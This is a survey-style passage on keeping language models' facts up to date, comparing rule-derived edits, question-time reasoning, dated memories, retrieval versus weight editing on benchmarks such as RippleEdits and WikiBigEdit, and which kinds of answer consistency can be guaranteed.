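Low scores on logical generalization could mean that the model lacks a fact it needs or that it doesn't apply the rule. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) separated these causes by stating the missing facts in the question. They used Llama-3-8B with an improved version of MEMIT. Accuracy on the composition questions rose from 33.2% to 68.4%, but accuracy on logical generalization rose only from 19.3% to 33.1%, so the model still got most of the logical questions wrong when it was given the facts.

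### Three questions about one stored edit

Suppose a memory of edited facts holds the sentence "The sibling of Prince is Nicholas Carminowe" among thousands of others, and MeLLo receives three questions. Each question has only one hop, so the model would probably use it as the search query.

| Question and search query | What the retriever might find | Rule to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | The sentence about Prince, which shares a name and the relation | If A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling |
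| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's mother? | The sentence about Prince, or one about somebody else's mother | Siblings have the same mother |
| How many siblings does Prince have? | The sentence about Prince | Add the new sibling to the old ones and count |

The question about Carminowe's siblings is the easiest. Retrieval will probably work, and a capable model should be able to read the sentence in reverse. GWalk would miss this edit because it searches only the subjects of its triples. A complete answer must also include Tyka Nelson, so the model has to know that she is Prince's sister and infer that a sibling's sibling is usually a sibling too.

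Finding the sentence isn't enough to identify Carminowe's mother. Because it doesn't mention mothers, it contradicts no tentative answer, and the self-check would reject it as irrelevant. The model would have to write the subquestion "Who is Prince's mother?", which can't come from splitting the original question. The rule that siblings share a mother is also unsafe, because half-siblings may have different mothers. The same rule could also assign Carminowe's mother to Prince. RippleEdits treats Prince's mother as unchanged, but the edit alone doesn't determine that.

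The retriever should easily find the sentence for the question about the number of siblings, but the sentence contains no number. If the model's tentative answer is a number, the model may find no contradiction in its self-check and keep the old count. If the model treats the sentence as a full list of siblings, it will answer "one". The correct answer is the old count plus one, if the old count was right.

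MeLLo has a related problem with the simpler question "Who are Prince's siblings?" When it finds a contradiction, it replaces the tentative answer with the stored object, so it could drop Tyka Nelson. Storing the edit as "Nicholas Carminowe is also a sibling of Prince" would make this less likely, but MeLLo's templates are designed for edits that replace an object.

### Deriving the consequences when the edit arrives

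One remedy is to work out an edit's consequences in advance and store them as further edits. Cheng, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing*, do this with a system called RULE-KE, which they add to MeLLo and other methods. In their example, an edit moves Tom from Amazon to Twitter, and a user asks who Tom's boss is. The question doesn't mention a company, so MeLLo has no obvious way to split it. The missing link is a rule:

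$$\text{company}(x, y) \wedge \text{owner}(y, z) \rightarrow \text{boss}(x, z)$$

In words, if $x$ works for company $y$ and $z$ owns $y$, then $z$ is $x$'s boss. RULE-KE uses such rules as follows:

1. Before any edits arrive, a program searches Wikidata for patterns of this form and gives each rule a quality score between 0 and 1.
2. When an edit arrives, RULE-KE compares its relation with the relations in each rule's conditions. It uses a rule if the similarity multiplied by the quality score exceeds 0.8.
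3. It fills in the remaining variables, here the owner of Twitter. It looks in the edited-fact memory first and asks the language model if it finds nothing there.
4. It stores the conclusion, "Tom's boss is Elon Musk", as another edit.

The question about Tom's boss then needs only one lookup. Cheng and colleagues built a test set from 17 rules with two conditions each and ran MeLLo on it with GPT-3.5. These are the accuracies in per cent, by the number of edits in a batch:

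| Method | 1 | 100 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 29.1 | 23.7 | 10.1 |
| MeLLo with derived facts | 62.5 | 45.7 | 32.4 |

The gains are large, but the questions suit RULE-KE because each one depends on the kind of rule it searches for. On MQuAKE-CF, whose questions are ordinary chains of lookups, RULE-KE raised MeLLo's accuracy with all edits stored from 35.8% to 42.1%.

ChainEdit applies the same idea to weight editing. It found 3,120 candidate rules in Wikidata, prompted the language model to rate how generally each one holds, and kept those rated "True" or "Usually True". It then turned these rules into instructions for particular edits. When an edit changes someone's father, for instance, the program prompts the model for the new father's spouse and makes that person the mother. It then writes the original and derived facts into the weights together.

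With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, this raised logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%. However, the share of original edits the model could recall fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT handles several edits to the same subject badly. An improved version of MEMIT avoided most of this loss, with recall falling from 98.8% to 98.2%. An external store wouldn't have this problem, since it can hold any number of sentences about one person.

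### Deriving them when the question arrives

The other remedy leaves the store unchanged and has the model reason from the edit to the answer. RippleCoT (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts five worked examples into the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, a written line of reasoning and an answer. In one example, the new fact is that Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*, and the question is what nationality the book's author is. The reasoning identifies Dawkins, then his country, and concludes "British". The program picks the examples whose questions most resemble the user's.

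On RippleEdits, the researchers mainly used the edits about popular entities. They report these accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | GPT-J | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 48.4 | 68.7 |
| MEMIT | 50.2 | 59.3 |
| "Imagine that" and the new fact | 26.1 | 82.0 |
| The same, with "Think step by step" | 30.2 | 43.2 |
| RippleCoT | 47.5 | 89.8 |

The worked examples helped both models, although both weight editors still scored slightly higher on GPT-J. Telling Vicuna only to think step by step nearly halved its score, so the form of the reasoning matters.

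Each model has only one score, which doesn't show whether RippleCoT helps with logical generalization. Its examples come from MQuAKE and demonstrate chains of facts. They would help a model find the profession of Prince's sibling, but they don't show how to reverse a relation or count a list. The paper's figures also need some caution, because it gives MeLLo's accuracy on MQuAKE-CF with GPT-J as 41.2% in one place and 20.3% in another. The higher number matches its figure for GPT-3 with 3,000 edited instances, so it may have been copied from the wrong model.

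RippleCoT can also search a large set of edits by using the model's written reasoning as the query, which works if the reasoning mentions the edited fact. For the question about Carminowe's mother, a line such as "Carminowe is Prince's sibling" would find the right sentence, but the model has no basis for writing that line until the edit is in its input.

### What each remedy costs

Rules cover only the consequences that a person or program has listed. RULE-KE's rules link a chain of conditions to a single new triple, so they can express that siblings share a mother but can't be used to count Prince's siblings. Dong and colleagues also note that Wikidata doesn't contain every useful pattern, and that their method drops rules that hold only under particular conditions. A model that reasons at question time isn't limited to a fixed list, so it can in principle handle counts and exceptions.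 But it has to find the edit first, and GPT-3's results show that a model may not draw the conclusion even when given the edit.

Some consequences are much easier to derive after a question is asked. Suppose the edit changes Twitter's owner instead of Tom's employer. To store every consequence, RULE-KE would have to list all of Twitter's employees and give each a new boss. Cheng and colleagues found that this backward step fails more often, because many subjects can share one object. A question about Tom's boss avoids this difficulty because it concerns only one employee.

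Storing consequences also makes the memory larger. At the threshold that worked best, RULE-KE multiplied its size by about 3.9, so 1,000 edits would become about 3,900 entries. The retriever then has more similar sentences to tell apart, and accuracy fell slightly on questions that no edit affected. A lower threshold adds still more entries, while a higher one loses useful rules, which reduced performance more in the RULE-KE tests. Dong and colleagues warn that the number of derived edits could grow exponentially as the set of rules expands. RippleCoT adds nothing to the store, but it lengthens the prompt for every question, including the many that need no inference.

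A wrong rule does more lasting harm when its output is saved in a store than when it affects a single answer. One of the rules mined by ChainEdit infers nationality from a person's country of birth. If an operator corrects the birthplace of someone born abroad, this rule could replace a correct nationality with a wrong one. The mistake would then be stored in the same form as a checked edit. Asking the model to screen the rules helps only sometimes. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, screening raised ChainEdit's logical generalization from 53.0% to 60.0% with one editor, but only from 63.0% to 63.3% with another.

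The JNO researchers checked a sample of their own rule-derived facts and judged 95.1% correct for RippleEdits and 90.6% for another dataset. If RULE-KE's derived facts were as accurate as the RippleEdits sample, the 2,900 additional entries in the example above would include about 140 errors. An operator can read and delete these incorrect entries. Faulty reasoning at question time affects only one answer, but it leaves no entry to correct, so the same mistake can recur.

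Withdrawing an edit is simple if the model derives the edit's consequences only when answering a question. Once the operator deletes the sentence about Prince, the model no longer has a basis for calling Carminowe his sibling. If the store also holds derived facts, deleting Tom's move to Twitter isn't enough, because "Tom's boss is Elon Musk" is a separate entry. The program then has to record which edits, rules and trained-in facts produced each conclusion. If two edits independently support the same conclusion, it should stay until both are deleted.

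A system could limit this bookkeeping by storing only consequences that hold by definition, such as the reverse of a sibling relation, with a link to the original edit. The model would make less certain inferences when a question needs them. Carminowe's siblings would be easy to look up, without adding a doubtful claim about his mother to the memory.

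## Many updates over time

An edited-fact memory kept since September 2022 would contain four edits for the British prime minister: Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. Each was correct when the operator added it. The sentences differ only in the name, so a retriever gives them nearly equal scores for "Who is the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?" MeLLo takes only the closest sentence, so it could get any of the four. Its self-check can't identify the current edit either, because if the model learned "Starmer" in training, a sentence naming Truss contradicts that answer just as much as one naming Burnham.

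Deleting the three older edits corrects the answer to this question, but they may be needed later to answer who was prime minister in 2023. If two sources name different prime ministers for the same day, the operator has to find out which is right before deleting anything.

### Replacing the old edit

*Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, AAAI 2025) uses the term "secondary editing" for a further change to a fact that has already been edited. In the paper's example, the memory contains one sentence giving Paris as the next Olympic host and a later one giving Los Angeles. When a model receives both sentences, it responds that they contradict each other.

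Their system, KEDKG, stores edits in a knowledge graph and handles each new one as follows:

1. A relation-extraction model turns the sentence into triples.
2. An entity linker matches each name to its Wikidata entry, so that "U.S." and "United States" count as the same entity.
3. The program looks for a stored triple with the same subject and relation, and deletes it if there is one.
4. It adds the new triple.

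The researchers measured the effect of the deletion step by running KEDKG without it, using Llama-2-7B. On MQuAKE-CF, removing the step changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point when the graph held the edits from 1 or 100 cases, but lowered it from 48.3% to 41.1% when the graph held the edits from all 3,000. On MQuAKE-T, which has no conflicting edits, accuracy on final answers stayed the same.

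This is weak evidence about facts that really change twice. The conflicts come from MQuAKE-CF cases that happen to contradict each other, so the "newer" edit is the one the program loaded later. The gain is also puzzlingly large. Seven points is about 216 cases, but the audit of the benchmark found only a few outright contradictions, and each deletion leaves the system unable to answer the case that relied on the deleted edit.

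Overwriting also causes errors for relations that allow several objects, like Prince's siblings. From "The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins", KEDKG also extracts the reverse fact, that *Misery* is a notable work of Dawkins. If a later edit attributes a second book to Dawkins, the program deletes the first, although both can be true. To overwrite safely, it would need a list of the relations that allow only one object at a time.

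Conflicting edits are a problem for weight editors too. *AlphaEdit+* (2026), the successor to *AlphaEdit*, is designed for edits that conflict with each other or with facts already stored in the model. *LOKA* (2026) spreads updates over several trained memory units and uses a learned router to control when they activate.

### Keeping the old edit and its date

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, built a benchmark that needs the old versions. It stores each fact with a date, as a subject, relation, object and timestamp. There are 513 such facts from January 2024 to October 2025, in ten areas such as company leadership, sports transfers and economic policy. One sequence follows the title of world's richest person:

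| Date | Holder |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | Elon Musk |
| 28 January 2024 | Bernard Arnault |
| 5 March 2024 | Jeff Bezos |
| 2 April 2024 | Bernard Arnault |
| 8 June 2024 | Elon Musk |
| 10 September 2025 | Larry Ellison |
| 11 September 2025 | Elon Musk |

Some questions need one of these facts ("Who was the world's richest person on August 20, 2025?"), and others need several (everyone who held the title during 2024). The hardest questions combine different subjects, such as which company's share price rise made Musk lose the title on 10 September 2025. The benchmark also includes questions about events before 2024, which the models should have learned in training.

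These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent. LoRA fine-tuning trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. Plain retrieval puts the four closest facts in the prompt. Chronos is the researchers' own system.

| Method | Before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
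| WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 |

Plain retrieval works fairly well with a single date but poorly otherwise. Using GPT-4o, a stronger model, helped only a little. It scored 86.7% on one date, 50.5% on several dates and 25.4% on several subjects.

The drop on events before 2024, from 46.0% to 10.8%, is weak evidence about retrieval itself, because the prompt restricted the model to retrieved facts and the store contains nothing from before 2024. In Chronos, the model also lists relevant events it recalls from training. Without that step, GPT-4o's score on these questions fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. A system like MeLLo, which keeps the model's own answer when no edit applies, shouldn't have this problem.

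The model edited with WISE output "Elon Musk" for all five dates in 2024 on which the title changed hands or the record began, which was correct for two of them. Liu, Cao and Li attribute the repeated answer to later edits overwriting earlier ones. But WISE's scores are almost identical to the unedited model's in every column, so its edits may never have taken effect, and "Elon Musk" may be the answer the model learned in training.

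#### Searching by date

Text vectors represent dates poorly, so Chronos handles them separately. The model first extracts the entities and the time window from the question. The program then scores each stored fact by its similarity to an entity and by its distance in time from the window:

$$\text{score} = 0.75 \cdot \text{sim} + 0.25 \cdot e^{-\Delta/180}$$

Here sim is the text similarity, and Δ is the number of days between the fact's date and the window, or 0 if the date falls inside it. The program sorts the retrieved facts into one timeline of all events and a separate one for each entity. The model can add events it remembers or request one more search before it answers. With GPT-4o, removing the time term lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on questions about one date, 8.7 on questions about several dates and 11.9 on questions about several subjects.

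The formula's time term favors the wrong fact in the question about 20 August 2025. The correct fact dates from 8 June 2024, when Musk regained the title. That is 438 days earlier, so the time term adds only 0.02 to its score. The fact about Ellison, dated three weeks after the day in question, gets 0.22. Chronos can still answer correctly, because it retrieves four facts for each entity and the model receives them in order. For a fact that holds until the next change, it is simpler and better to take the latest entry for that subject and relation dated on or before the day in question. This rule gives Musk here, and it would let an operator keep the entries for all four prime ministers in the memory. It fails only if the memory has missed a change.

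Sorting the entries before the model sees them seems worthwhile, because models aren't good at tracking changes on their own. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tested 14 models on a stream of text in which facts changed several times. The models detected changes late and were distracted by other text in the stream. Systems that let a model manage its own memory had the same problems.

#### When sources disagree

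The memory needs to store the date on which a fact took effect separately from the date on which somebody reported it. Suppose a web page published in August 2026 still names Starmer as prime minister after he has left office. If the program dates the entry by publication, its latest-entry rule will wrongly treat him as the current prime minister.

If two sources give different names for the same day, dates can't be used to choose between them. KEDKG would keep whichever sentence it processed last. An operator could instead rank the sources by trust, or keep both entries with their sources so that the model can report the disagreement.

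### Half a million changes from Wikidata

The tests so far involve at most a few thousand edits. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger benchmark, WikiBigEdit, with 506,035 question-answer pairs based on changes to Wikidata between 1 February and 1 July 2024. The pairs arrive in eight intervals of between 26,790 and 121,754 pairs each. A program creates the pairs by comparing successive copies of Wikidata, so it can extend the benchmark whenever a new copy appears.

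The program drops every subject-relation pair with more than one object, which avoids the problem of Dawkins's two books. The remaining facts include changes in the world, but many are just additions to Wikidata. For example, one question is about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. The benchmark therefore tests how well a method stores facts in bulk more than how well it replaces outdated ones.

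Each edited question comes with a reworded version and another in the voice of a persona, such as a pirate or a detective. To test locality, the program adds a question about a similar fact with a different answer. It also joins pairs of changed facts into two-hop questions. For example, one links "podcast" to the iPod, the source of its name, and then to Apple, the iPod's maker. Only about 3.9% of the changes could form such pairs.

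#### Weight editors at this scale

On Llama-2-7B, the accuracy of ROME, its variant R-ROME, and MEMIT on the edited facts fell to nearly zero within the first 250 updates. WISE performed comparably to retrieval for up to about 500 updates, then declined, and after 10,000 it was no better than the unedited model.

MEMIT was designed for large batches, so Thede and colleagues also gave it 10,000 updates at once. The model didn't collapse, but it answered fewer of the edited questions correctly than before the edit. With batches of 1,000 or 5,000, the first batch went well, but later ones ruined the model. MEMIT's success with 10,000 simultaneous edits on GPT-J doesn't carry over to this model and these facts. A developer who receives updates every week also can't save them all for a single batch.

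#### Retrieval and fine-tuning

Only retrieval and LoRA fine-tuning, with or without merging, still worked after all eight intervals. With merging, the new weights after each interval are a mixture of 75% of the previous model's weights and 25% of the fine-tuned model's. The retrieval system compares the user's question with the stored questions and adds the two closest, with their answers, to the prompt.

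This table averages the detailed results over the five models in the study, all with 7 to 8 billion weights.

| Method | Edited questions | Reworded | Persona | Two hops | Similar unedited facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.4 | 43.3 | 37.7 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 52.8 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuning with merging | 63.3 | 58.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 55.7 |
| Retrieval | 97.1 | 84.3 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 54.1 |

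The differences between rows are more informative than the scores themselves. The paper lists 82% of the questions as unsolved before any update, which doesn't fit an accuracy of 45% unless the measure gives partial credit, for instance for each correct token. The main text also gives lower figures than the table for retrieval on reworded and persona questions (78.6% and 66.2%) without explaining the difference, but retrieval scores far higher than the alternatives with either set of figures.

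Retrieval scored 97.1% on questions that its store contains word for word, so reworded questions are a fairer test. With rewording, accuracy on older updates fell as new ones arrived, because the store contained more and more similar entries.

The last column shows accuracy on the unedited facts. This differs from the usual measure of locality, on which the unedited model would score 100%. Accuracy rose by about ten points with both retrieval and merging, so these methods improved some answers they were supposed to leave unchanged.

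On two-hop questions, retrieval did barely better than merged fine-tuning. The system searched once, using the whole question, which doesn't name the middle entity. It found the first fact in fewer than half of cases and both facts in only 10%. Even when it found both, the models answered about as well as with the first fact alone. MeLLo splits the question into subquestions to solve this search problem, but Thede and colleagues didn't test any method that does this. Larger models would probably also be better at combining the facts, since those in *ImplicitHop* had no trouble combining two facts from a prompt.

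### Filtering what the search returns

For every question, WikiBigEdit's retrieval system puts the two closest entries in the prompt, whether or not they are relevant. Selective contextual reasoning, a method from He and colleagues, adds a filter. The retriever picks the stored statements closest to the question. The model then gets a separate prompt with instructions to return the one that matches the question, or "no relevant fact" if none does. If it returns a statement, the final prompt contains that statement and the question. Otherwise, the final prompt contains only the question.

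This check is simpler than MeLLo's. The model judges only whether a statement is relevant, and it hasn't yet written an answer that it might fail to revise. But the method never splits a question into steps.

He and colleagues compared it with ten editing methods, applying the edits one after another and testing at the end. They also made the test harder than usual by using free generation, in which the model has to continue from its own words. Many earlier evaluations use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct beginning of the answer before it predicts each next token, so a model that would have gone wrong at the first word can still get credit for the rest. They counted an answer as correct if the expected text appeared in the first 30 tokens.

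These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after 839 counterfactual edits about well-known people, places and things, in per cent:

| Method | Edits recalled | Rewordings | Other answers kept | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| WISE | 1.9 | 2.4 | 88.7 | 6.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5 | 42.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| GRACE | 95.4 | 0.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 |
| Selective contextual reasoning | 92.4 | 83.6 | 98.0 | 35.3 |

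MEND, two fine-tuning methods and a variant of ROME recalled at most 3% of the edits. For this model, MEMIT and PMET needed more graphics memory than the researchers had.

The 98.0% result, measured on deliberately misleading questions, is the most useful one for anyone building an edited-fact memory. For example, after an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, one question asks for his mother's name. Such questions are so similar to the stored sentence that a similarity threshold can't separate them from questions about the edited fact, but the model could usually tell them apart.

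How well the filter works depends on the model, though. With the older Llama-2-7B, the method recalled only 52.3% of the edits, while GRACE recalled 91.9%. On a second dataset, even Llama-3.1 recalled only 78.9%, so its answers to direct questions missed about a fifth of the stored facts.

The score for consequences is low partly because the method searches only once. Errors in the answer key may also contribute. In the paper's example, the expected answer to a question that calls the actor "Di Caprio" is still "USA" after the edit to Syria.

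#### Filtering by period

*Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRAFT, a benchmark built from monthly figures from China's National Bureau of Statistics and the annual accounts of 390 listed companies. A program can download new figures as they come out. The similar facts that can mislead retrieval are figures for other periods. Before editing, five models answered fewer than 2% of CRAFT's questions correctly, compared with 35% to 76% for MQuAKE-T, so a high score on CRAFT can't come from training data.

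The facts come in pairs, and answering one question about each pair requires both facts. For example, if one edit gives a company's total assets as 2 million and another gives its liabilities as 1 million, the question is about its debt ratio, which is 0.5. Temporal locality is not clearly defined in the paper, but it appears to test whether an edit for one period leaves answers about other periods unchanged.

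The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, with the score for official statistics first and company accounts second. KEDAS is the researchers' own method.

| Method | Edits recalled | Temporal locality | Questions that combine two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.6 / 4.3 | 0 / 4.0 | 13.7 / 7.6 |
| WISE | 47.5 / 32.7 | 29.7 / 49.6 | 41.3 / 34.4 |
| IKE | 99.8 / 100 | 5.5 / 27.5 | 43.0 / 40.7 |
| KEDAS | 99.8 / 99.9 | 100 / 62.5 | 81.2 / 56.0 |

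With IKE, which always puts edits and worked examples in the prompt, the models recalled nearly every edit but changed most of their answers about other periods. Most of these changes replaced one wrong guess with another, because the models knew almost none of the figures. More worryingly, IKE also changed about 89% of Llama's answers to unrelated reading-comprehension questions, compared with only 18% for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

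KEDAS stores each edit in three forms: a question with its answer, a plain statement, and a statement that uses other names for the terms. When a question arrives, a small trained classifier removes irrelevant edits from the search results. If any remain, a version of the model fine-tuned to use edits answers the question; otherwise, the original model does. Without the classifier, temporal locality on the official statistics fell from 100% to 5.4%. Without the extra forms, accuracy on questions that combine two edits fell from 81.2% to 71.0%.

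The classifier was trained on other CRAFT questions, so it may do less well on new kinds of fact, as its weaker score on company accounts suggests. The alternative, asking an untrained model what is relevant, is also risky. Tang and colleagues tested EREN, an older method that does this, and it recalled only 22% to 24% of the edits with Llama-3.1. They blame its default prompt, which needs adjusting for each model. Using a similar idea with a different prompt, He and colleagues got 92.4% from the same model, so operators should test the filter's wording on their own model before relying on it.

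### What an update costs

A weight editor does its work once for each edit, while a retrieval system does extra work for every question. He and colleagues timed the ten editors on Llama-2-7B. ROME took 12.0 seconds per edit, MEMIT 9.7, AlphaEdit 16.1 and WISE 21.2. MEND took only 0.3 seconds, but it needs training beforehand. After editing, most of the models answered in 1.6 to 1.8 seconds. ROME would need about 70 days to process WikiBigEdit's half a million updates one by one, and WISE about 124 days, compared with the 151 days in which Wikidata accumulated them. In *CaPEdit*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) report a newer editor that takes about 18% as long as most others.

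In the WikiBigEdit tests, retrieval roughly doubled the time the model took to process a question, while fine-tuning added almost no time. Longer prompts took longer to process, and processing with 100 retrieved entries took three times as long as with one.

If retrieval adds 1.6 seconds to each answer, the two sets of timings imply that seven questions take roughly as much extra time as one ROME edit. A busy service answers seven questions almost immediately, so weight editing should take less computing time overall. More careful retrieval widens the gap, because selective contextual reasoning needs two model calls per question, Chronos at least four, and MeLLo at least one per hop. He and colleagues describe their method as efficient, but they timed only the competing methods.

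The calculation leaves out how the edits affect the rest of the model. After ten ROME edits, Llama-2-7B recalled all ten but kept only 26% of its correct answers to the locality questions. After 100 edits, it scored zero on every measure. An operator would then have to restore the original weights and start again, so the edits would have saved nothing.

### When to change the weights anyway

Some models run without a retriever. A company that publishes a model's weights can't make users attach its memory of edited facts, so a correction has to be in the weights to reach them.

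A fact may also matter when the user doesn't ask about it. A request for a short story set in Downing Street in autumn 2026 may not mention the prime minister, so a search using that request may not return the Burnham edit. A fact stored in the weights can influence any text the model writes. Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuned model, for example, used the false baking temperature when planning a bakery's budget.

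For either purpose, the evidence favours fine-tuning on many facts together over editing them one at a time. LoRA fine-tuning on all 513 dated facts gave 71.2% accuracy on questions about one date. When He and colleagues used AdaLoRA, a closely related method, to train a model on one fact after another, the model recalled 0.4% of the edits. The data and scoring differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Merged fine-tuning was the only method on WikiBigEdit that kept improving the model without slowing it down, and it nearly matched retrieval on two-hop questions.

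A developer can combine the two approaches by fine-tuning the model every few months on the changes so far and keeping only newer changes in the memory, which stays small and easy to search. The memory should still hold any fact that has to be exactly right, because even merged fine-tuning scored only 63.3% on the edited questions.

### What deployed assistants do

Commercial assistants mostly rely on search. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024. The user can request a search, or the model can choose to search when a question seems to need current information. The model's choice acts as a scope classifier, with the web in place of a list of edits. The web contains superseded versions of facts, often without clear dates, so the model has to resolve conflicts that an operator could have removed from a curated memory.

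Some developers also write a few facts directly into the system prompt. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Opus 4 in its Claude apps, from May 2025, includes the fact that Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election and took office on 20 January 2025, with an instruction not to mention this unless it is relevant. The prompt also gives the current date and puts the end of the model's reliable knowledge at January 2025, so the training data had only just begun to cover the inauguration.

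This is in-context editing without a retriever. The fact is present in every conversation, so the model can use it in a story or a letter even when the user never asks who the president is, and it doesn't depend on a search to find it. The instruction about relevance replaces a filter. But the model has to process these sentences in every conversation, including those about cooking or code, so the method suits a handful of facts that many people ask about. The other half a million changes have to come from a search or from the next round of training.

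## Which kinds of consistency can be guaranteed

An operator who keeps corrected facts in a memory usually wants consistent answers, but "consistent" can mean at least five things. Suppose the memory holds the edit (United Kingdom, head of government, Keir Starmer → Andy Burnham). The table gives one failure for each meaning.

| The output should agree with | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The stored edit | The system names Keir Starmer as prime minister. |
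| Its answers to other phrasings | It answers "Andy Burnham" to "Who is the UK PM?" and "Keir Starmer" to "Who runs the British government?" |
| What the edits and other facts jointly entail | It names Victoria Starmer as the prime minister's wife. |
| Its answers to different questions | It names Burnham as prime minister, then gives "prime minister" as Starmer's current job. |
| The edit, even when nobody asks for the fact | It addresses the prime minister's invitation to Sir Keir Starmer. |

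A system can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If it always answers "Starmer", its answers agree across phrasings but never match the edit. Answers can also contradict each other even when nothing has been edited. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) reports a model that called oxygen colourless and then gave its colour as blue. The model also named oxygen as the gas that plants produce, but gave the colour of "the gas plants produce" as green.

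The last row matters most for agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose memory lists its user as free on Friday afternoon. A second entry, based on the first, marks a 3 pm review meeting as feasible. The user then mentions a flight on Friday afternoon. An ordinary memory system corrects the first entry but keeps the second, which the flight doesn't directly contradict, so the assistant books the meeting.

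### The argument, premise by premise

When a question depends on a chain of facts, the argument that a memory leads to the right updated answer has five premises, and each is certain only under special conditions.

1. The system splits the question correctly, with one subquestion per fact. This would be certain if users picked the subject and relations from a menu, or wrote the query in a formal language themselves.
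2. At every hop, the system finds the relevant edit if there is one, and uses no irrelevant edit. This would be certain if every subject and relation had a unique identifier and the program looked up exact matches instead of similar sentences.
3. The model adopts the edit. This would be certain if the program copied the stored object into the answer and gave the model no say.
4. The model knows the unedited facts in the chain, and they are still true. This would be certain only if a complete and current database supplied them.
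5. The consequence lies on the chain. This would be certain if the system accepted only chain questions, or if it had a complete set of rules for everything else that an edit implies.

If all five hold, the answer is right, one hop at a time. The question names the first subject. If an edit covers that subject and relation, the system finds and adopts the new object. If not, the model supplies the old object, which is still correct. Either way, the next hop starts from the right subject, and so on to the end of the chain. (The argument also assumes that the edits are true and don't contradict each other.)

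So the reasoning is valid, and any doubt concerns the premises. The premises can be made certain, but doing so removes much of the reason for using a language model, which is that people can word questions freely and get facts nobody has entered in a database.

#### How small error rates add up

Suppose that at each hop the system writes a good subquestion 97% of the time, retrieves correctly 95% of the time and adopts the edit 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, and they are more generous than most measured ones. Leaving out the last two premises, the chance of getting a hop right is

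$$0.97 \times 0.95 \times 0.98 \approx 0.90$$

Over four hops, this gives about 0.67 if the errors are independent. Answering 99% of four-hop questions correctly would require each of the twelve steps to fail no more than about once in 1,200 attempts.

Errors usually aren't independent. If each step keeps its own overall success rate, the chance that all twelve succeed can be anywhere from 60% to 95%. It is 60%, which is 1 minus the sum of the twelve failure rates, if no question has more than one error. It is 95%, the success rate of the weakest step, if the errors all fall on the same questions.

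Errors probably cluster somewhat, because some questions are harder than others. For example, if the success rate per hop were 100% for half of the questions and 80.6% for the other half, the average would still be 90.3%, but the system would answer 71% of four-hop questions correctly instead of 67%.

One error can also cause others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that about 20%, 48% and 33% of failures on three tests of AI agents fit this pattern, although it acknowledges that judging individual steps is subjective. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the main experiments in that work found the effect at every model size, but not when the model reasoned before answering. In a chain of facts, the first error already breaks the chain, so later errors only remove the chance of recovering by luck.

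A more serious problem is that the calculation uses the same error rate for the fourth hop as for the first. MeLLo's accuracy on long questions fell much faster than it would with a constant error rate, so 67% is probably optimistic for a system with these success rates on short questions.

### What holds by construction

Some properties of an external memory follow from its design and need no measurement. Adding an edit doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the memory restores the original model exactly. An operator can also read the list of edits and reverse any of them, although reversing an edit's stored consequences requires a record of which edit produced them.

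If the program inserts nothing into the prompt, the model also gives each possible answer with the same probability as before the edit, because its weights and input are the same. This applies to systems with a filter that can pass on the user's question unchanged, such as SERAC. It doesn't apply to MeLLo, which puts demonstrations before every question and a retrieved edit after every subquestion. Even with a filter, the guarantee holds only when nothing is inserted, and the filter can misclassify questions.

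If a program runs the whole query on a knowledge graph, the guarantee is stronger because the answer has to agree with the graph. Two phrasings that translate into the same query get the same answer, and answers to different questions come from the same set of facts.

All of this depends on a correct translation from English into the query language. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a way to catch some bad translations of logic puzzles. The model writes only the formal specification, and a solver searches for a solution. If there is none, the solver returns a minimal set of conflicting conditions, which the model uses to revise the translation. But a wrong translation can also have a solution. If a model turned a question about the prime minister's wife into a query about the king's wife, the graph would return "Queen Camilla" without any sign of an error.

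An answer that agrees with the graph is also only as reliable as the graph itself. If the graph lists Nicholas Carminowe as Prince's sibling but lacks the reverse link, a query for Carminowe's siblings returns nothing, and GMeLLo then uses the model's own answer, which has no guarantee.

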